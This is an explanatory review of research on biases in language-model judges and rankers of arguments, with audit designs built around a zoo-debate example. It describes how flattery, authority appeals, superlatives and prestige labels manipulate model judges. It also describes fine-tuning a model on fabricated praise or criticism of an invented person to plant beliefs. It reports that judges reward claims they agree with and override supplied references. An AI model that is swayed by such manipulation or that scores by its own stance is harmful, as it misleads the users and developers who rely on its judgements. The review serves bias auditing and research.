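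The researchers then had an early Claude model edit the paragraphs that answered yes. Some edits changed the style, for example by adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone. Others made the text more obviously relevant, for example by adding a line at the top to identify the question it addressed. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the style edits had little effect or lowered the win rate, while the relevance edits raised it substantially. The models tested were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, which have all long since been replaced.

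In the later paper *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted seven persuasive devices into solutions to mathematics problems: flattery and appeals to the majority, consistency, reciprocity, pity, authority and identity. These raised the scores of wrong solutions by up to 8% on average across six sets of problems. Appeals to consistency had the largest effect, and combining devices strengthened it. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warning the judging model in the prompt didn't remove the effect.

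*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (2026) introduced FramingBench, the broadest test of persuasion on rankers. It applies 19 techniques from advertising and communication research to articles that compare products, without changing the product specifications. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on ten kinds of consumer product, and all seven ranked products differently when the wording changed. The strongest of the 19 techniques put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

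*Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how models choose software tools, shows how much models can differ. It added one feature at a time to a tool's description and measured how often a model picked that tool. A feature with no effect would leave that rate at 50%.

| Feature added | DeepSeek | o4-mini | Claude | Four models pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superlatives | 93% | 99% | 48% | 85% |
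| Promised outcomes | 61% | 97% | 53% | 73% |
| Appeal to authority | 82% | 74% | 50% | 71% |
| Popularity with other users | 61% | 71% | 51% | 62% |
| Neutral control | 59% | 49% | 51% | 52% |

DeepSeek picked the tool with the neutral edit 59% of the time, barely less than the 61% for promised outcomes and for popularity. Without the neutral edit as a control, both of the other edits would have seemed persuasive. Claude seems unaffected in this test, but in a related experiment with increasing levels of marketing language, it picked the marketed tool 69% of the time at the third level and only 29% at the fourth. Testing features one at a time can therefore miss the effect of combining them, which most authors do.

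In the same study, adding a concrete specification raised a tool's share by 39.6 points for one of the models, and adding a superlative raised it by 39.2. This is a concern for ranking arguments because a ranker with the same tendency would reward the phrase "the most cruel institution ever devised" about as much as a citation to a welfare study.

### Why the results conflict

In ConflictingQA, a model answered a question, and the researchers inferred from the answer which text had convinced it. In the later tests, the model scored, chose or ranked the texts directly. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the win rates, so the two kinds of task can give different results even for the same model. A ranker is closer to the later tests, because it has to judge the texts themselves.

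The texts also differed in how closely their content matched. Two web pages about aspartame contain different facts and may not address the question equally well, and these large differences in content can outweigh the effect of style. FramingBench holds the product specifications fixed and varies the wording. Matched arguments about zoos similarly keep the content constant. An auditor should therefore expect larger style effects in matched pairs than in a mixed pool.

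The findings may conflict partly because researchers label edits differently. One of ConflictingQA's relevance edits added a sentence that made the text's stance obvious, which an advertising researcher might call framing. Some of the style edits rewrote whole paragraphs and may have removed words that connected the text to the question. Better models may also detect rhetorical features that older ones missed. Testing the original edits on a current model, once by asking for an answer and once by asking for a ranking, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the models.

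Product and mathematics tests can prove that wording changes a ranking even when the facts stay the same. They can't show how large the effect is for arguments, or that the effect is always a mistake. A persuasive description doesn't improve a magnesium supplement, and flattering the grader doesn't correct a sum, but the wording of an argument is part of the argument. Pity, for example, is relevant to whether tigers should live in zoos.

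### Emotional appeal

The closest test on real arguments is *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025). Chen and Eger collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German from parliamentary debates, an online portal and a set written for research. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same question, but one was emotional and the other calm.

In each pair of arguments, GPT-4o rewrote the emotional one to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional. Three crowdworkers per text compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals and rated how similar their content was. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences. Five people then judged the original and rewritten versions of each pair for how convincing and how emotional the arguments were.

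People compared each version of an argument with the same rival argument, never with the other version. In the zoo example, they judged the emotional tiger argument against a calm argument about confinement, then judged a calmer version of the tiger argument against the same rival. Chen and Eger chose this design because a reader who sees two versions of one text may rely on a general belief about whether emotion ought to count. The same precaution makes sense when testing models.

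The change in emotion left people's verdicts unchanged in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source. When verdicts changed, the direction depended on the material. In the British parliamentary debates about war, refugees and migration, emotion made an argument more convincing in 25% of cases and less convincing in about 19%. On the online portal, each effect occurred in about 18% of cases. In the German arguments written for research, which covered health, law, finance and politics, emotion helped in 14% of cases and hurt in 30%. Some of these changes are probably noise, since people also change their verdicts when the argument stays the same. The gap between helping and hurting is therefore better evidence of emotion's effect than either figure alone.

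Eleven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a similar pattern on average. They kept their verdicts in roughly 48% to 68% of cases, and for all but one model emotion helped more often than it hurt. But they predicted people's verdicts on particular arguments poorly. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy across the three possible verdicts, ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, and guessing would score about 0.33. A model can therefore favor emotion about as much as people do overall and still promote the wrong emotional arguments. The annotators also disagreed with each other, and all five gave the same verdict on at most 16% of pairs.

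GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest model also marked emotional arguments down more often when the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy. A developer who tells a ranker to "avoid fallacies" may therefore make it penalize emotional arguments.

### Machine-written text

More and more people write with a chatbot's help, so a ranker's bias toward chatbot prose can affect whose arguments get seen. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias with descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between a human description and a machine one, in both orders, without being told who had written them. They were asked to recommend a product, paper or film, not to judge the prose. Thirteen research assistants did the same task with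 descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item described | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-3.5's version | Models chose GPT-3.5's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is largest for products, where most people preferred the human description and the models nearly always chose GPT-4's. For papers and films, people liked GPT-4's text too, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough.

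Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts, 21,828 valid choices in all, and confirmed the main finding. He also asked whether models favour their own text in particular. His model splits the share of choices that went to the machine text into parts:

share = average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the chooser + own-text premium

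The premium is a model's extra tendency to choose its own writing, after accounting for the "appeal of the writer" (how often models in general choose that writer's text) and the "leaning of the chooser" (how often that model chooses machine text in general). For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 points. Pooled over all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would probably have detected a premium of 3.4 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

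So the models all preferred machine prose, with little sign that each recognised and favoured its own. Polishing an argument with one chatbot may therefore help it with rankers built on others. Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts decided the result for a median of 40% of items. Because each pair appeared in both orders, these items pulled the shares towards 50%, so the preference on the remaining items was stronger than the table suggests.

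An older dataset that Żatuchin reanalysed does show a large own-text premium of 14.8 points. In that dataset, models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. A passage by the same model tended to support the answer that model would have given anyway, so a preference for its own text is hard to distinguish from agreement with its content. Contested arguments raise the same difficulty. If a chatbot writes an argument for zoos and then ranks it highly, the cause could be the prose or the conclusion.

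One explanation for the shared preference is familiarity. A text has low perplexity when a model can easily predict it. Earlier work that *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews suggests that judges favour low-perplexity answers, even ones they didn't write. If so, the preference for chatbot prose and the bias against dialect could be the same preference, and an unintended one, since models are trained on far more standard English than anything else.

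### Dialect, register and second-language English

The most detailed evidence on dialect concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what linguists call White Mainstream English.

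The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated all the texts into African American Language using rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 models then identified the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When the researchers compared scores for the same answer in both varieties, every model scored the mainstream version higher, with medium to large effects of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models also scored mainstream answers higher when the prompt itself was in African American Language.

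The result was different for a second set, which contained 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly from Twitter, that people had translated into mainstream English. Six models preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the originals and two showed no clear preference.

Mire and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the unusual texts in the second set, which had no prompts, whereas reward models are designed to score responses to a prompt. The direction of translation may also have contributed, because the dialect versions were the translations in the first set and the mainstream versions were the translations in the second. Speakers had rated the rule-based translations only moderately natural, at 3 out of 5. A model that gives lower scores to awkward rewriting would therefore look biased against the dialect in the first set and in favour of it in the second. To separate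 dialect bias from this effect, an auditor could ask speakers of both varieties to write each argument in each variety from the same list of points, so that neither version is a translation.

Readers' own language can affect the list too. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) found that six retrievers all did worse when health questions were in African American Language, and part of the gap remained when only the dialect differed. In *Out of Style* (2025), changing the formality of search queries cut the share of answers that one system found in its top five results from about 41% to 28%. These studies show that someone who types "zoos kinda messed up or nah" may get a worse pool of texts than someone who types "Should zoos exist?" They don't show how the ranker treats a post written that way, because they varied only the queries. Rankers in social feeds have tended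 to choose posts with longer words, which suggests a preference for formal writing but could also reflect the posts' topics.

There is less evidence on second-language English, and most of it is indirect. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to texts in languages with little training data, but an essay in Swahili differs from an essay in English by a Swahili speaker. Wu and Aji's finding about grammatical mistakes is more relevant. If evaluators penalize grammatical mistakes more than false claims, people writing in their second language are likely to rank below fluent writers whose claims are false.

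An auditor could test this with real errors by taking arguments written by people who learned English as adults, having an editor correct only the grammar, and comparing the ranks of the original and corrected versions. Inserting random mistakes into fluent text would be easier but less realistic, because learners' mistakes follow patterns and some make a text much harder to understand than others do.

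### Who the ranker thinks wrote it

A name, job or country attached to an argument can change its rank even when the text is identical. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The statements appeared either with no source or with a label attributing them to a person, to someone from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

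Without a label, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. On the war in Gaza, the label slightly raised agreement for DeepSeek and Mistral.

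In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when the same words were attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should accept Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. This suggests that the label lowered the score because the statement conflicted with the views the model associates with a Chinese author, rather than by imposing a fixed penalty.

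A model ranking arguments about zoos might do the same to a zookeeper who argues against zoos. An auditor should therefore test every author label on arguments from both sides, and also test the arguments without labels. If each label appeared on only one side, the auditor couldn't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the stance. Germani and Spitale measured agreement with statements written by models, not rankings of human arguments, so the size of the effect on those rankings remains unknown.

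Prestige can also have a large effect. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* reports that adding affiliations such as Google DeepMind or MIT cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 32.5% in the paper-reviewing task where extra length hardly affected the model. Labels seem to matter most when the items are of middling quality, as most arguments are. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compared real and fictional brands in lists of ten products. Excellent products ranked first and poor ones near the bottom under either kind of name, but among middling products, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 and fictional ones 5.6.

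Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?*, had models rank Wikipedia articles and found that, for neutral queries, GPT-4 gave articles about women almost exactly the same average exposure as articles about men. Because the test compared the articles' subjects rather than their authors, it does not show whether GPT-4 would treat women's arguments equally. The models also saw only the articles' titles, so they could not have responded to anyone's writing.

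### When a preference for style is a fault

A ranker can reward clear writing and real references without objectionable bias, because both are part of the quality it is supposed to measure. Readers get nothing from an argument they can't follow, and a real reference lets them check a claim. Invented references, superlatives and famous employers don't make the tiger argument any better, so rewarding them is a mistake under almost any standard.

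The 2024 preprint of the machine-text study, *AI-AI Bias*, distinguishes between judging a text and using it as evidence about something else. A shopper who chooses a lamp because a chatbot wrote its description has made a poor inference about the lamp. The style of an abstract, however, may be a fair sample of how the whole paper is written. With an argument, the text itself is being judged, so a preference for machine prose is easier to defend than it is with lamps, provided that readers find the prose clearer.

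Comparing a model's preferences with those of human readers is one way to check that. If people and models preferred a style equally, it would be reasonable to think that the style helps. A large gap, like the one for products, suggests that the model is responding to something readers don't value. But agreement with people doesn't show that a ranker is unbiased. Many readers look down on dialect, and a ranker that matched their preferences would reproduce that prejudice.

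How polished a text is also depends on the writer's schooling, native language and, increasingly, software. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good model to avoid losing out to those who have one. In a consultation on a zoo ban, a zoo's communications office would barely notice the expense, while a retired keeper writing by hand might not know that using a model would help. If heavy use of a chatbot makes essays more neutral, as *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found, a ranker that favors chatbot prose also rewards authors for being less clear about what they think.

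A developer may still choose to favour one style, depending on the kind of democracy the ranker is meant to serve. As in the example of formal writing, an auditor can then calculate how much that choice disadvantages each side by counting how often each side uses the favoured style in the original, unmatched pool.

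## Testing for a preference for one side

Suppose an auditor rewrites all ten zoo arguments in the same plain style and the ranker still puts the ones in favour of zoos on top. The ranker may have a stance bias, or the arguments for zoos may be better. Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot separate a text's quality from a judge's liking for one of its fixed features, so the ranking can't show which explanation is right. Researchers who test whether models favour their own writing face the same problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that a raw difference in scores can reflect both bias and real differences in quality.

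The auditor therefore needs material in which both sides are equally good, or in which quality can't matter. Four designs try to supply it.

| Design | Example | Why quality should not decide the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirrored arguments | The same survey, with opposite findings and opposite conclusions | Both sides use the same structure and the same kind of evidence |
| Pairs rated equal | An argument for zoos and one against, both by real people | A politically mixed panel gave them the same score |
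| Bare claims and their negations | "Zoos should close" and "Zoos should not close" | Neither gives any reason |
| Invented subjects | Praise and criticism of a person who does not exist | No true answer favours either side |

### Mirrored arguments

To make a mirrored pair, the auditor writes an argument for one side, then changes only the words needed to make it support the other. For example, "A survey found that most visitors left the zoo knowing more about wildlife, so the city should keep it" becomes "A survey found that most visitors left the zoo knowing no more about wildlife, so the city should close it." The two arguments match in length, source and structure, but one may still be stronger, because the city might have other reasons to keep a zoo that teaches visitors nothing.

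*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used a related design. Models chose between a left-wing and a right-wing option, and saw each pair in both orders. Two judges rated each option separately for extremity, emotional intensity and assertiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100. The left-wing options scored 2.5, 2.3 and 0.2 points higher, and all three differences could easily be due to chance. The unmodified model picked the left-wing option 70% of the time (95% interval, 64% to 76%). Position had a strong effect, as the model picked the left-wing option 78% of the time when it came first and 61% when it came second.

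Matching the tone rules out one explanation for this lean. It doesn't rule out merit, because two options can be equally assertive and one of them still be more reasonable. But the study also fine-tuned the model, meaning that it trained the model further on a chosen set of texts, and ran the same options again. A version labelled Econ-Right picked the left-wing option 42% of the time, and one labelled Econ-Left 86%. The options hadn't changed, so their quality can't explain the gap. In the earlier notation, with c as each version's bias towards the left-wing option:

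log-odds for version 1 = θᵢ − θⱼ + c₁

log-odds for version 2 = θᵢ − θⱼ + c₂

Subtracting one line from the other removes the quality terms and leaves c₁ − c₂, if the extra training changed the model's bias but not how it assesses quality. An auditor can use this difference to show that one ranker leans further left than another, but not to determine whether either is neutral.

### Pairs that a mixed panel rates equal

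Arguments written by real people are closer to what a ranker handles, but they need human ratings, which raters' own opinions can affect. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, consider whether readers' existing beliefs could explain persuasive effects that seem to come from language.

*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) uses simulated reviewers to study how balanced a panel has to be. The reviewers' ratings depend partly on an item's quality and partly on its ideology, and a statistical model tries to separate the two. When the reviewers' average ideology is at the centre, the model's quality estimates stay largely accurate even if the items lean heavily one way. When the average moves off-centre, the estimates shift substantially with it. Some distortion remained even with a centred panel in two variants where the reviewers' tastes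 took a different form from the one the statistical model assumed.

Noise in the ratings causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the arguments for zoos really are better on average, and that one argument on each side gets the same score. The argument against zoos did better than its side usually does, so luck probably helped it more, and the argument in favour is probably still the better of the two. If r is the reliability of the ratings, then on average

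gap left within matched pairs = (1 − r) × gap between the two sides

Ten raters per argument gave IBM's collection a reliability of about 0.59. If quality and rating errors each follow a bell curve of the same width on both sides, matching on those scores would leave 41% of any real difference in quality between the sides. A fair ranker would then seem to favour zoos. With about 30 raters, a fifth of the difference would remain. The auditor can correct for this by pulling each score towards the average for its side before matching.

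Models behave erratically on close pairs. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 15,000 pairs of IBM arguments, 1,000 on each of 15 topics, with each pair shown in both orders. Both models agreed with the human preference least often where that preference was weakest. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers separately, the average gaps between answers were only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, neither statistically significant. When asked to choose between answers, the same models still named winners, and often changed them between runs. Close pairs are still the right ones for this test because a small preference for one side is most likely to affect the choice when the arguments are similar in quality, though detecting it takes many pairs.

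A language model is a poor substitute for the panel. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models' ratings did not reflect which arguments the original studies had classed as strong or weak. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet place three control answers on a political scale. A clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5. Either the models misplace the centre or the balanced answer was slightly left-wing, and an auditor relying on these models could not tell which.

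### Bare claims

A claim stated without reasons contains no argument to judge, so it and its negation should get the same low score. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether models mistake agreeing with a text for finding it persuasive. Its dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are subjective, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as insulting stereotypes. The arguments include bare assertions and developed cases, and those for opposite positions have matching structures. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

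In one example, the model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. When "cannot" replaced "can", the model gave it a 6 and praised its reliance on evidence, although the sentence cites none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

Under one prompt wording, every model scored the negations of harmful claims higher than the originals, by between 0.78 points (Qwen3-4B) and 2.56 points (Aya-Expanse-8b). The largest gap in any test was about 3.4 points out of a possible six, for misinformation rated by a version of the open model Tulu 3. Developed arguments were also affected. A bare claim that a model agreed with could score 6 or 7, while a well-made case for the other side scored 1 or 2.

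Zahraei and colleagues also read the explanations that eight of the models gave for scoring bare claims at 5 or more. In 1% of cases, the model cited specific studies or institutions that were not in the claim. In 11%, it appealed vaguely to experts or a scientific consensus. In the other 88%, the stated reason for the high score was that the claim was true or widely accepted, often after the model had noted that the claim offered no support. One model called a claim about sexual orientation "quite persuasive" while noting that it lacked evidence.

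None of the four prompt wordings removed the effect for harmful or false claims, even though at least one told models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed. In 35% to 43% of conditions, explicit instructions to set agreement aside made the gap larger. Researchers usually count believable reasons as part of logical quality, and a reader who knows that bleach is poisonous has grounds to find one sentence more convincing. That would be a fair defense of the models if the prompt had asked which sentence was more believable.

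Researchers still rely on such instructions. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026) used GPT-4o to grade the logic of answers to value conflicts and told it not to reward or penalise any stance. The instruction may have worked for those questions, but including it is not evidence that it did.

### An invented person

When a test uses real claims, a model may favour one side because that side is true, which in many settings would be a virtue. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on made-up documents about him. One version was trained on 1,002 documents that praised him and the other on 836 that criticised him. Since Anvik doesn't exist, neither version could be more accurate than the other.

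After the praise, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. The scores moved in opposite directions, so a general change in how generously the model marked can't explain them. This is the best evidence in the study that a model's beliefs cause the difference in scores.

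The average effects were much smaller than these examples. Favourable training raised scores for bare praise by about 1.2 points and lowered scores for the stronger negative arguments by about 1.1. Hostile training raised scores for bare criticism by 1.3 and lowered scores for bare praise by 1.7. Some of the largest swings also started from scores that look odd. In the published examples, the model rated "is smart" at 1 and "is compassionate" at 7 before training, although both are bare compliments to a stranger.

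The training was also intense, with 40 passes through the praise and 500 through the criticism, though the effect of the criticism was already stable after 100. Ordinary training rarely repeats documents so often. The experiment shows that beliefs can distort a model's judgement of arguments, but not how much a belief acquired in the usual way would do so. It also suggests that a zoo company could unintentionally bias a ranker's treatment of arguments about zoos by fine-tuning it on the company's own brochures.

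### When the gap grew

Tulu 3's developers released versions from successive stages of training, so the researchers could see at which stage the gap increased. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the last stage, it receives rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

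| Stage of Tulu 3 | Gap for harmful claims, across four prompts | Gap for misinformation, across four prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.76 to 1.99 | 2.40 to 2.44 |
| DPO | 2.34 to 2.44 | 3.07 to 3.41 |
| Checkable rewards | 2.38 to 2.48 | 2.97 to 3.42 |

Most of the gap was there after the first of these stages, DPO widened it, and the last stage changed little. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data rather than the optimisation method because it persists through all three stages. But each stage changed both the data and the method, so comparing the stages can't show which was responsible. Separating their effects would require running DPO on the same kinds of questions with different preferred answers.

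Their audit of two safety datasets supports the idea that training data affects the scores. WildJailbreak, one of the two, contained 42 examples of white-superiority claims for a model to refuse and none of Black-superiority claims. Similarly, Gemma 2 9B rated "Black people should be allowed to own property" at 7 and the same sentence about white people at 1, on the grounds that the second sentence perpetuated racism. Equal scores may not be a reasonable expectation, because Black people were historically denied property rights, but a score of 1 for an ordinary legal right is hard to defend. The link between the dataset and the scores is only a correlation, since nobody retrained Gemma on a balanced set.

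### Essays and debates

Rankers seldom order one-sentence claims, so it matters whether the effect carries over to longer texts. The researchers tested 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes in other tasks with seven models. In one task, the models graded well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. In another, the models scored two debaters who gave structurally identical speeches, with the positions swapped as a control.

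| Model | Bare claims: gap | Good essays: loss for a harmful conclusion | Debates: lead for the true side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

(All figures are in points and come from the harmful claims.)

The four models had similar gaps on bare claims but very different ones on essays. Llama's gap nearly vanished on full essays, while Gemma's almost doubled. A test on bare claims is quick and easy to interpret, but it evidently can't predict how a model will treat developed arguments, so an auditor should test both.

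Asking a model to explain its reasoning made the bias worse in 40% of conditions. In debates, the margin by which OLMo favored the true side rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and its explanations referred to factual accuracy instead of the structure of the speeches. In a third task, fact-checking against a supplied document, models overrode the document when it contradicted what they had learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found a similar effect when LLM judges graded answers against a reference that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

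### From false claims to contested ones

The gaps reported so far, and the finding that no prompt wording helped, all concern harmful or false claims. The 473 subjective claims are the ones that resemble "Should zoos exist?", and a gap of two or three points may not apply to them. Models are trained heavily against racist stereotypes and medical falsehoods, and presumably much less on questions about zoos. Also, a ranker should usually put the accurate side higher on settled questions.

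The models were also mostly small. Eight of the twelve with individual gaps for harmful claims have nine billion parameters or fewer, and two of those eight are stages of Tulu 3. But size alone may not help much, since DeepSeek v3.2, by far the largest open model in the group, had the second-highest gap, at 2.51 points.

Other evidence points to a weaker effect, or a different one, on contested questions. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5-chat tended to pick arguments against its own answer when comparing arguments on subjective questions, the opposite of what Zahraei and colleagues' result would predict. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasion with what had persuaded real people and found only slight agreement. The mismatch depended on how people had built their arguments and hardly at all on the type of claim. Models gave more weight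 than people did to credibility signals and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. This suggests that an argument's wording may often matter more than its subject, but it doesn't rule out stance bias, because claims of the same type can take opposite sides.

### Judges on questions without a consensus

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) on questions that people disagree about. The questions came from ten datasets covering moral dilemmas, personal tastes, cultural norms, unsolved scientific questions and political controversies. Where human answers were available, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. Each model answered the questions itself, then judged arguments for both sides that another copy of the same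 model had written in up to 100 words each.

The researchers counted a response as neutral if the model called the question debatable, declared a tie or gave both sides the same score. On controversial questions, neutrality fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when models compared two arguments instead of answering the question, and by 46 to 68 points when they scored the arguments separately. The models could always declare a tie but rarely did, even on questions they had described as open.

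This is strong evidence that a chatbot's careful answers don't predict how it will judge, but weaker evidence of stance bias, because the measure doesn't depend on which side the judge picks. A judge that picked the argument for zoos half the time and the argument against them half the time would score zero for neutrality without favoring either side. The arguments may also have differed in quality. Radharapu and colleagues observed that the judges focused more on reasoning and presentation than on stance, and often declared a tie when both sides argued well.

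In a side experiment by Radharapu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-word stances such as "yes" and "no", and became extremely neutral between them. In the bare-claim test by Zahraei and colleagues, claims got 6 or 7 if the model agreed with them. The difference could come from the questions, which had no accepted answer in one study and mostly had one in the other. It could also come from the prompts, since Radharapu and colleagues asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and a single word has no depth. Running contested claims through both prompts would show which explanation is right and would take little work.

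In another experiment, one model judged debates between copies of another. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever model debated. How often the judge picked a winner therefore depended mainly on which model was judging, so an auditor can't assume that results for one ranker apply to another.

### A lean towards "for"

A model can favour the side that answers yes to a question. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 American controversies from the debate site ProCon.org, with 517 arguments for and 498 against. They had a model rephrase each question as a neutral description and two positions, then asked models to choose a position without showing them any arguments. They ran each of six wordings 15 times. All five models that answered the full set chose the "pro" side more often than the "con" side on most issues.

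| Model | Issues on which "pro" answers outnumbered "con" answers |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.7% |

With 107 issues, Gemini's figure has a 95% interval from about 48% to 67%, so its lean could be chance, but Llama 8B's could not. The models may lean this way because they favor affirmative statements, or because they agree with the proposals that ProCon's editors chose to write up, many of which concern reforms. On 21 issues, all five models took the same side nearly every time, and all five supported the view that AI is good for society. Asking each question in both its original and a reversed form would separate a preference for affirmative statements from agreement with the proposals.

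These stated positions changed easily once the prompt included arguments. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when shown only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when shown only arguments against. A single opposing argument could be enough to change a model's position. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act when shown only arguments against the law, but did so just 6.7% of the time when one argument in favour was among them. Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of runs without arguments, but never refused when the prompt included arguments from both sides.

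Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found similar shifts in four other models on 62 political statements, though the shifts varied by model. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), Mistral's average moved from −0.28 to 0.79 with supporting arguments and to −0.58 with opposing ones. Supporting arguments hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's average. Llama 3.2 became slightly more favourable even when a single prompt contained an argument against the statement.

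To test whether a ranker favours its own opinions, an auditor should record those opinions before showing it any arguments. The same bias matters in AI search, where the written answer takes its arguments from the sources the ranker chooses. If one text can reverse a model's conclusion, a ranker with a slight stance bias could change the whole answer by leaving that text out.

### The newest models

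No published study appears to test the frontier models of late 2026 directly for stance bias as judges or rankers of arguments. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), one of the nearest studies, had GPT-6-sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 35 debates that GPT-6-sol had produced. GPT-6-sol rated the justifications in these debates at 2.75 out of 3, while the other two models' ratings averaged 1.95. Frontier judges can evidently still be biased, but this bias concerns who wrote the text.

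*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested language models as rankers of partisan material. It measured whether they matched recommendations to the political leaning of a user's viewing history, and found that changing the instruction substantially changed the result. A ranker could often match items to users in this way without favouring either side overall, by giving left-wing viewers left-wing items and right-wing viewers right-wing ones.

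A direct test would be inexpensive. Testing ConvinceQA's 473 subjective claims and their negations with four prompt wordings would take 3,784 short ratings per model. A test with matched human arguments would cost more, mostly to pay the panel.

### How sure 59% is

Suppose a mixed panel has rated 200 pairs equal, and the model picks the argument "for" in 118 of them, with the same winner in both orders every time. That is 59%. If the pairs are independent, the usual 95% interval is

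0.59 ± 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 200) = 0.59 ± 0.068

or roughly 52% to 66%. It excludes 50%, so the auditor might report a lean towards "for".

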